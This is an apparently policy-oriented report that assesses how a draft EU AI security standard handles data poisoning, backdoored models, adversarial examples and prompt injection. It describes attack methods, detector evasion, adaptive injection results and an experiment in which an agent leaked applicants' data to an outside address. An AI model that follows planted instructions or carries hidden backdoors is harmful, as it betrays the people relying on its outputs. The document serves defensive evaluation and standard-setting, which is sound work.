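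Automatic filters can scan all the data, but they must miss very little. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are not, a filter must catch at least 150 of the 250, or 60%. An attacker who expects this can plant 2,500, and the filter must catch 96%. Hu and colleagues also warn that poison written as ordinary prose is hard for filters to detect.

Tests of outlier filters, which look for text that does not fit its surroundings, support this. *SCOUT* (2025) compared defences on three small language models that had a backdoor in a therapy-diagnosis task. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 95–100% of the time. One standard filter reduced this to 67–76% and another to 86–93%. *SCOUT*'s own method reduced it to 25–44%, which is still too high for a diagnostic product to be safe to sell.

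### Poisoned medical advice

Poisoning can do serious harm without a secret trigger. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from a hospital database. They fine-tuned several models on 1,000 of the summaries, paired with either normal or deliberately harmful answers, and tested them on the other 200.

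| Share of patients for whom the model recommends | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| An MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Poisoning barely changed scores on general benchmarks. The GPT-4o model with poisoned drug advice scored 80.2% on a standard set of medical questions, compared with 80.8% for the clean version. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell harmful answers from clean ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Rephrasing the patient notes before the model read them reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 43% in GPT-4o and 17% in Llama. An attacker could largely get around this defence by also training on rephrased notes.

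The models' weights were larger than normal after poisoning, but a buyer would notice this only with a clean version to compare them with.

This attack should still be easier to catch than a backdoor. The poisoned models gave bad advice to most patients, so a provider who tested vaccine advice on a few dozen realistic cases would soon notice. The attack also needed many poisoned examples, and its effect on some recommendations kept growing as their share increased. For poisoning without a trigger, testing the product on the tasks it will perform is probably a better defence than any special detector.

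### Records, signatures and safe files

A provenance record documents where data or a model came from and who has changed it since. It can expose an unknown source and help a provider decide what to delete after an attack, but it cannot show that a reputable website hosted a poisoned comment, or that a recruiter with permission to add decisions invented some of them.

A digital signature is stronger evidence of origin. The developer signs a dataset or model with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed. This check would reveal whether someone had altered a signed model before passing it on. Such changes can be small. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment that planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while the model maintained its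 performance on other biomedical tasks. But like the hashes that ETSI requires, a signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the developer's original.

Providers can do more about model deserialization attacks, which run malicious code when someone loads a model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence. The risk depends on the file format, because Python's widely used pickle format can carry instructions that run on loading, while safetensors stores only the model's numbers and a description of them.

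Using safetensors takes little effort and closes this route for the weights. It offers no protection if the provider also runs separate program code that comes with the model, so the provider should inspect that code or first run it on an isolated machine. A safe format also has no effect on a backdoor in the weights. Clause 10.2 should require safe formats wherever they are available, because this measure works the same way for a hiring tool and a lift.

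### Poisoned reference documents

Many language-model products search a database for relevant passages and give them to the model along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add documents to the database can influence the answers without changing the model or its training data.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) added five planted texts per question to a database of 2.68 million clean texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The size of the database offered almost no protection, because a planted text only has to rank among the few passages the system retrieves for that question. Rephrasing the question or filtering out unnatural text did not stop the attack.

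*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the top results, and presents a more practical attack that got past four advanced defences. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) filters out planted texts using the fact that they have to match the target question unusually closely, while genuine texts tend to cover a broader subject. An attacker who knows about such a check will try to make planted texts resemble genuine ones, so it is too early to call any of these filters proven.

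Suppose the hiring tool consults a collection of documents about professional qualifications, and someone adds five that describe a worthless certificate as equivalent to a degree. The best prevention is to let only a few trusted people edit the collection. If the provider discovers the false documents, it can delete them and the tool will work normally again, with no retraining. (If the documents contain instructions to the model rather than false facts, the attack is a form of prompt injection.)

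### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. Its results appear in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme produced two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful. Reese and colleagues nevertheless considered the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models.

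Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, makes it easier to search for a trigger. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that poisoned them when given only the markers that normally open a conversation. The scanner collects this text and ranks phrases from it by how strongly they capture the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too.

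Khilar's method checks a suspect fine-tuned model without running it. It compares the model with the trusted original and with about five clean fine-tuned versions, then picks out the word piece to which the suspect's weights have become unusually sensitive. In the example above, it correctly returned "ledger".

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner without labeling which models are backdoored, and *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a detector for small add-ons to image generators. The table also includes Microsoft's results, reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

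| Method | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Two small language models | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 with two kinds of evasion; 0 of 16 and 0 of 8 with two others | 0 of 6 |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Eight language models | 3 of 3 | All 5 rated "suspicious" |
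| *TokenScanner* | Image-generator add-ons | 96.6% | 11.0% |

Microsoft's result is the most useful for a provider, but it applies to backdoors with a fixed response, such as always producing the same sentence. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested. A backdoor that moves a job application up a ranking might be similarly hard to find.

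Triggers that are not fixed phrases are another problem for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind the scanner, that a model will leak its trigger, using a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

False alarms are also a problem. If one image add-on in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 10,000 add-ons with *TokenScanner* would give about 10 correct alarms and 1,100 false ones. The scanner that rated every clean model "suspicious" could not clear any model for use. Even a correct alarm does not prove an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass.

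Khilar's method still found most triggers when training left unchanged the parts of the model that the method reads. The two attacks that defeated it completely matter more, since a serious attacker will read published research. One of them left the backdoor fully effective and the model's ordinary accuracy unchanged. Khilar also summarises proofs that, for certain types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, even by someone who has all the weights. These proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison the training data, and another researcher has argued that the trigger should be recoverable in that case. A provider therefore has more reason to trust a scan if it also trusts the model's developer.

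### Repairing a poisoned model

The hiring tool's provider can remove the poisoning by deleting the fake recruiters' decisions and repeating the fine-tuning, provided it has kept a clean copy of the base model and can identify all the bad data. The provenance record helps it identify that data.

Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is much less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that this weakened a backdoor only slowly, and Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. Restoring suspicious weights to their original values may not help either. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Some newer training methods do better, but Reese and colleagues concluded that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem. A provider who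 finds a backdoor in a downloaded model should replace the model.

### Which parts of the grid rest on proven techniques

The table applies the draft's five kinds of measure to poisoning of the hiring tool. "Proven" means the technique works reliably even if the attacker knows about it.

| | Data the provider trains on | Documents the tool retrieves | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Proven against outsiders without access, weak against permitted contributors | As for training data | Proven against altered signed files and code in the weights file, not against a backdoor from the developer |
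| Detect | Random checks work for small datasets if people can recognise the poison; filters are unproven | Unproven | Unproven |
| Respond | Proven: stop retraining and restore an earlier version | Proven: disconnect the database | Proven: switch the model off |
| Resolve | Proven if a clean copy exists and the bad data are known | Proven once the provider has found the false documents | Replacement is proven, repair is not |
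| Control | Depends on what the system may do and who reviews it | Same | Same |

The proven techniques for responding and resolving help only after someone has noticed the attack, and detection is the weakest row in the table. Control measures can limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody has found it. Hu and colleagues also consider it more practical to watch or restrict what an agent does than to rely on clean data. For the hiring tool, recruiters could score a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking. Large disagreements between their scores and the ranking would reveal that something was wrong, whatever the backdoor's trigger.

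### What a buyer can check

A provider that uses a model only through its developer's online service can't inspect the weights, verify the file or run Microsoft's scanner. It can only send the model inputs and look for odd behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by feeding each model's answers back to it as new questions. This revealed a trigger in 2.2% of attempts overall, but one of the six models never revealed its trigger. The test is worth running because attempts cost little and false alarms were rare, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

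A provider who downloads the weights can check the signature, insist on a safe file format and run a scanner. Khilar's method needs a trusted original, so it suits someone who buys a fine-tuned version of a well-known model. It can't help with a backdoor in the base model. If the developer has published its training data, the provider could search the data for a suspicious phrase, but would need to know which phrase to look for.

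None of these checks can show that a pre-trained model has no backdoor. Clause 10.2 should therefore not allow a provider to drop human review or other limits because a scan found no backdoor. It could also require providers to ask the model's developer for signed files and records of data sources, and to explain in the technical documentation why they used a model without these.

Poisoning resistance testing under clause 11.4 has a similar gap. The hiring tool's provider can plant fake records in a copy of its own data, but it can't do the same with the base model's training data without repeating the pretraining. It could instead plant a known backdoor in a test copy of the finished tool and check whether recruiters and monitoring detect the problem before a manipulated application leads to an interview. This test would produce a measurable result for clause 11.4 even with a downloaded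 model, because it measures whether the system limits the harm and doesn't depend on finding every backdoor.

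## Can models resist inputs altered to deceive them?

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the model can still choose the model's inputs. Clause 10.3 of prEN 18282, "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", covers this in two to three pages, using the usual five kinds of measure. Clause 11.5, "Adversarial testing", is about a page long. Adversarial testing is the only type of test with its own subclauses, which cover selecting the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and deciding how much the attacker is assumed to know.

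### How small is a "small perturbation"?

The preview from iTeh Standards defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared to a typical or expected one. Model evasion is broader and covers any attack in which the attacker "is able to alter correct behaviour" on particular inputs, however much the input changes.

The draft does not define "small", and whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. A black sticker that covers 5% of a stop sign is small by area, but it turns white pixels black, which is about as large as a change to a pixel can be. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a proposal for an international standard on testing image recognition, calls a patch on a stop sign a "small perturbation", so experts may well accept stickers as adversarial examples.

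Other alterations can hardly be called small. Rotating a picture changes nearly every pixel, yet the result looks natural. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which shifting only the hue and saturation of small test images cut some models' accuracy to below 10%. Attackers can also deceive a model without touching the object it is looking at. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on traffic sign recognition that use lasers and shadows.

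| What the attacker does | Adversarial example? | Model evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds faint noise to the whole image | Yes | Yes |
| Puts a small sticker on a sign | Yes by area, no by strength | Yes |
| Covers the whole sign with a printed poster | Probably not | Yes |
| Rotates the image or shifts its colours | Probably not | Yes |
| Submits an unaltered photo that the model happens to misread | Unclear: nothing has changed, but a note mentions "selecting" examples | Unclear: the model never behaved correctly on this photo |

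The word "small" in the definition of an adversarial example matters most for testing. Clause 11.5.2 is about identifying relevant "adversarial attacks", which a note in the definitions ties to adversarial examples. A lift manufacturer could therefore test its door camera against faint digital noise and ignore printed patterns, which a vandal is far more likely to use. Working Group 5 should delete "small" and define an adversarial example by its purpose, as an input altered or selected to make the system behave wrongly. The AI Act's phrase, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", has no size limit either.

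### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f(x) the model's scores for all possible labels. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

arg max f(x′) ≠ y, while |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The label with the highest score must be wrong, and no pixel value may change by more than ε, for example 8 of the 255 steps between black and white ("grey levels").

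An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which indicates how the model's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The standard method, projected gradient descent, works as follows, according to Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the error for every pixel value.
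3. Move every value a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Tiny changes to an image can deceive a model because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing one value by one grey level moves the model's score for "stop sign" by 0.0001, then changing every value by one level could move the score by about 15, provided all the changes push it the same way.

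### Attacks without a copy of the model

An attacker who can only send queries to a system has to work by trial and error. If the system returns exact scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of two almost identical inputs. If it returns only a decision, the search takes longer. *Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, estimates that such attacks need thousands of queries. At one query a minute, 10,000 queries take about a week, which gives the provider time to notice the attack.

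The same search works on text. A CV-writing service could register with the hiring tool as an employer, upload a client's CV and replace one word at a time with a synonym, keeping each change that raises the score. With 200 replaceable words and five synonyms for each, a full pass takes 1,000 queries. The provider could slow this down by limiting queries and rounding the scores. Instructions hidden in a CV are prompt injection, which requires different defences.

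These limits do not help if the attacker prepares the input on another model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using only publicly available image models, then showed them to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One assistant called a drug that can cause birth defects generally safe in pregnancy because it perceived a different picture from the one the user saw. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and task. The technique dates from 2016. A provider therefore cannot rely on keeping its model secret, particularly if it builds on a public one.

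### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. It is among the most effective defences, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other.

The main public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, tests image models against AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each of three image collections.

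| Image collection | Largest change per value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8 grey levels | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 8 grey levels | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 4 grey levels | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard gets 38% of images wrong when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to four grey levels, which people rarely notice. Ordinary models usually get almost every image wrong under the same attacks, so adversarial training helps substantially. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

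Robust models make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking. On 1,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, the robust model makes 212 mistakes and the best ordinary model makes 90. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked picture, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 16% of the pictures. Part of this 12.2-percentage-point gap on unaltered pictures arises because the two models have different designs. Bunzel found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points between ImageNet models of the same design.

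For most high-risk systems, attacks will make up much less than 16% of inputs. A provider could still prefer the robust model if attackers choose the most harmful mistakes, such as making a lift door close on a passenger. But clause 10.3 should not require adversarial training for every high-risk system. In a medical scanner that only hospital staff can use, adversarial training might harm more patients through ordinary errors than it protects from attackers.

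More data and larger models help, though *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites a study in which accuracy under attack levelled off near 90% on small images. This was partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. Adversarial training protects mainly against the alterations used in training. A door camera trained on faint noise may still fail on a printed pattern.

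### Input filters and detectors

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and process its inputs instead. Compressing, blurring or adding noise to an image may destroy a calculated alteration. Because this can reduce accuracy on normal inputs, OWASP suggests running the model on both the original and the processed image and raising an alarm if the outputs differ strongly. Other detectors check for unusual statistical patterns or use a second model trained to recognise attacks.

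An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise an image to both fool the model and evade the detector. Printed patches are also difficult to detect because every camera image already contains noise that can hide the signs of tampering.

Checking a series of inputs is more promising against attacks that rely only on querying the model. Hardly any honest employer uploads 1,000 versions of one CV, and the hiring tool's provider could detect this without knowing which words the attacker is changing. The attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that takes more effort. The check doesn't help against an input prepared on another model, because that input may arrive only once.

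### What a certified guarantee is worth

Certified defences come with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the result, so defenders don't have to respond to each new attack within that limit. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) already describes how to use formal methods for such proofs.

One widely used certified defence is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the model gives that answer with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, the result cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

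R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

R limits the total alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values by the same amount d, the total is √150,528 × d, or 388d. The guarantee therefore covers changes of up to 0.64 / 388 = 0.00165 per value, which is 0.42 of a grey level. That is about a tenth of the change allowed in the ImageNet test. The noise needed for this guarantee is about 300 times as strong as the change it protects against.

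A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values, so the limit is 4.7 grey levels per value, and the guarantee would cover only a sticker almost the same colour as the surface behind it. Raising p to 0.999 increases R to about 1.55, which allows a change of one grey level per value across the whole image. Stronger noise would also increase R if p stayed the same, but it makes the image harder to recognise, so p tends to fall.

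Unlike the other defences in this section, the guarantee holds within R even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Working Group 5 could accept it as evidence under clause 11.5 if the provider states R in terms an inspector can understand, such as grey levels. It should not count as evidence of resistance to stickers, rotations or shadows.

### Stickers on real stop signs

A physical attack must also work at changing distances and angles and in changing light. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four recent car models from leading brands. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. Cars fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the robot arm now does, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. But their cameras face much the same problem as those in other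 safety products.

Researchers reproduced three published methods that use stickers to make road signs invisible to a model. They designed the stickers on public models, then drove cars past the signs on an empty car park roof. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, 28 had no effect. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack designed on one model was tried on another.

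Part of the explanation may be the cars' memory, which is separate from the model. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker must work every time the car checks for signs. If the car checks 20 times and the sticker works 90% of the time, independently each time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The same memory makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign. A poster that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 checks.

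The cars' memory of stop signs cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because they also failed on the one car without it. The test was also limited to three runs per combination, in sunny weather and at 5 miles per hour. Most importantly, the researchers did not adapt their stickers to the cars, so an attacker who rented one of these cars and tried 50 designs might do better.

The result supports the JRC's view that providers should assess the whole system. The lift manufacturer could program the controller to treat the doorway as occupied once the camera detects someone, until a separate light beam confirms that it is clear. A printed pattern would then have to fool the camera from the moment the person appeared, and even that would fail if the beam could keep the doors open by itself.

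### Why defences pass fixed tests and fail adapted ones

Yu and colleagues examined a defence that scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The defence adds a decoy label for each real one, so a model that recognises ten kinds of object has 20 outputs. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards the decoy for "cat", and the finished system treats that decoy as "cat".

AutoAttack searches for an alteration that makes any other label score higher than "cat". The decoy's score is the easiest to raise, so the attack stops there and the system still gives the correct answer. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers the scores of both "cat" and its decoy. With this attack, accuracy fell to 29.52% for the same model and the same limit on the size of the alterations.

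Other defences hide the gradient, which is known as gradient masking. If a system coarsely rounds every pixel value before passing it to the model, a very small change usually has no effect, and step 2 of the standard method gives the attacker no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by querying the system or using another model. OWASP calls gradient masking fragile when used alone, but the same chapter lists it among the ways to make a model robust. Because OWASP's material influenced the draft, Working Group 5 should check that clause 10.3 does not accept gradient masking as sufficient.

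A fixed test can mislead even if nobody intends to cheat. Developers try several defences and keep the one with the best score, which may be the one that best exploits a weakness in the test. *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit adapted attacks for this reason. If clause 11.5 prescribed a fixed list of attacks, providers would also be tempted to choose whichever defence scored best, with market access at stake.

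### What clause 11.5 should require

The draft cannot ask providers to try every known attack. BSI counted about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. The standard proposed there, ISO/IEC 25959, would select attacks by risk:

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to test |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use | Simple attacks with little or no knowledge of the system |
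| Significant | An automated supermarket checkout | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world |
| High | Object recognition in self-driving cars | Attacks with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences |

ISO lists this standard as still in development, and it mainly covers images, but clause 11.5.4 could already adopt the last row as the default for high-risk systems. Full knowledge is the safer assumption even when a provider believes outsiders have no copy of its model, because models leak, attackers can use public models in place of secret ones, and a test that assumes less knowledge may measure only how hard the tester tried.

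The clause would also need to specify what counts as a proper attack. A 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), calls for adapted attacks, a variety of methods and a check that each attack has run long enough. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adds evidence that testing at a single size of alteration gives unreliable results. In the language of a standard, this could become:

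- The tester shall adapt at least one attack to the system's defences and aim it at the whole system, including filters and detectors.
- The tests shall cover several sizes of alteration, and any stickers, lighting or rewording that an attacker could realistically use.
- The tester shall show that running the attack for longer no longer lowers accuracy, and shall compare it with a query-only attack. If the query-only attack does better, the defence is probably hiding the gradient.
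- The provider shall keep the attack code and settings so that an inspector can repeat the test.

The last requirement would help meet the Commission's demand for reproducible tests, because another laboratory could repeat the recorded attack. A more skilled tester might still find a stronger attack. The acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 determine which results are good enough.

Adapted attacks require expertise that a provider with eight employees may not have. The standard could let such companies skip testing the model's resistance if they claimed none. They would then have to assume that an attacker can make the model give any answer, and show that the rest of the system keeps the harm acceptable. The lift manufacturer could do this by feeding "doorway empty" to the controller while a test dummy stands between the doors. For the hiring tool, the test with a planted backdoor would serve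 the same purpose.

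## Does the draft deal adequately with prompt injection?

An applicant may be able to fool the hiring tool by hiding an instruction in the CV, without having to test hundreds of synonyms. Article 15(5) does not list this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

The preview from iTeh Standards shows that the draft defines two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system instructions while interacting with it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker embeds instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or web page. In both forms, the attacker wants the system to act contrary to its intended use.

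A doctored CV could fit both definitions, because the applicant uploads it directly but the recruiter uses the tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives almost the same example and calls it indirect. Working Group 5 could settle the question by adding the CV as an example.

### Less than a page on generative AI

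Prompt injection would most naturally fall under clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)". In DIN's edition, that clause is less than a page long, since clause 11 starts on the same page. The five attack families in Article 15(5) share about eleven pages, which are divided by kind of measure, while clause 10.6 has no such divisions. Clause 11 has no heading for prompt injection tests, although the "red-team testing" in clause 11.8, in which testers play the attacker, could include them.

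Defenders of the draft can reply that its general method already covers the problem. Clauses 7 to 9 require the provider to look for AI-specific weaknesses and threats, whatever they are called. A CV with a hidden instruction also meets the draft's broad definition of model evasion, so the five kinds of measure in clause 10.3 should apply to it. Many high-risk systems, such as the lift's door camera, do not take instructions in words, so a long clause on language models would be irrelevant to them.

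Critics can reply that the draft seems to be built around older classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "doorway empty". For instance, its definition of an adversarial example suits altered images better than hidden instructions. A deceived classifier gives a wrong answer, but a deceived agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or a database) might send other people's applications to the attacker. Adversarial training on noisy pictures does not help prevent this.

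The definitions make it hard for a provider to argue that prompt injection falls outside the draft. But a provider could follow every measure designed for classifiers and still give an agent far too much access. Whether clauses 10.3 and 10.6 prevent this depends on their wording, and on which defences work.

### Why a model may obey a CV

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

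A language model has no such boundary. It receives the provider's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts what text comes next. Training can make the model favour the provider's instructions, but it does not enforce a separation. Operating systems can mark areas of memory as data so that the processor will not execute them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), no widely adopted equivalent exists for language models.

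Strictly separating instructions from data might not even be desirable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a rule against following instructions found in data may be too restrictive, because agents are useful partly for their ability to act on new information. For example, a job applicant might use a cover letter to ask the employer to phone after 5 p.m. and to rank the application first. Both requests are instructions inside data, but the hiring tool should respect only the request about phoning.

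Deployed products have this weakness too. A Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions with a one-line request, according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*. This direct injection exposed only the chatbot's own configuration. An indirect injection against an agent with access to a company's files could do far more damage, and the attacker would not need an account.

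### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most thorough test of published defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It examined 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

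Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated methods generated an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding and used the result to improve the next attempt. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows results for defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to trust | Above 95% |
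| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same action | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

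Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The image defence with decoy labels failed in a similar way once attackers adapted to it. *Kairos* (2026) is equally critical of defences that only mark untrusted text or train the model to rank its instructions. It reports that, on the same benchmark, these defences either left the attack success rate near that of an undefended agent or disabled the agent.

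A job applicant would find these attacks harder than the researchers did. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. An applicant may get one upload and no feedback except a rejection letter weeks later. But the human competitors also had only limited feedback, and in a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A CV-writing service could also develop a working text once and sell it to hundreds of applicants.

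Filters still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues consider them a useful but limited part of a defence. Many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject legitimate applications.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does not try to recognise attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts, which would work like this in a hiring agent:

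1. A "privileged" model reads only the recruiter's request and writes a plan, such as "open the new applications, summarise them and send the summary to the recruiter".
2. A "quarantined" model reads the applications and writes the summaries. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every action.

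A hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. The privileged model never receives the instruction, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks, with five language models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which now looks too generous.

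The benefit also varied by model. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for the older GPT-4.1, but even without CaMeL, none of the attacks on GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% of those on Fable 5 had worked. The attacks were not adapted to the models, so it would be premature for a provider with a strong model to conclude that CaMeL has large drawbacks and almost no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero for GPT-5.5 as general robustness. CaMeL's protection of the plan, unlike a trained model's resistance, does not depend on recognising an attack.

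That protection can fail when several agents work together. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, all using CaMeL, to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Passing the data through a separate channel reduced successful attacks in the main test to zero, but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

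The experiment ran without any of the security rules that CaMeL can enforce. A simple ban on emailing outside addresses would have stopped this leak. But CaMeL relies on the tools being trustworthy, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes, so even with such rules it would not help if the email program were malicious.

The hiring tool has a more basic problem. CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but the quarantined model still reads the CV and can misjudge it. If the plan is "score each application and sort by score", an instruction in the CV might cause that model to award full marks, which would rig the ranking even though the plan ran exactly as written.

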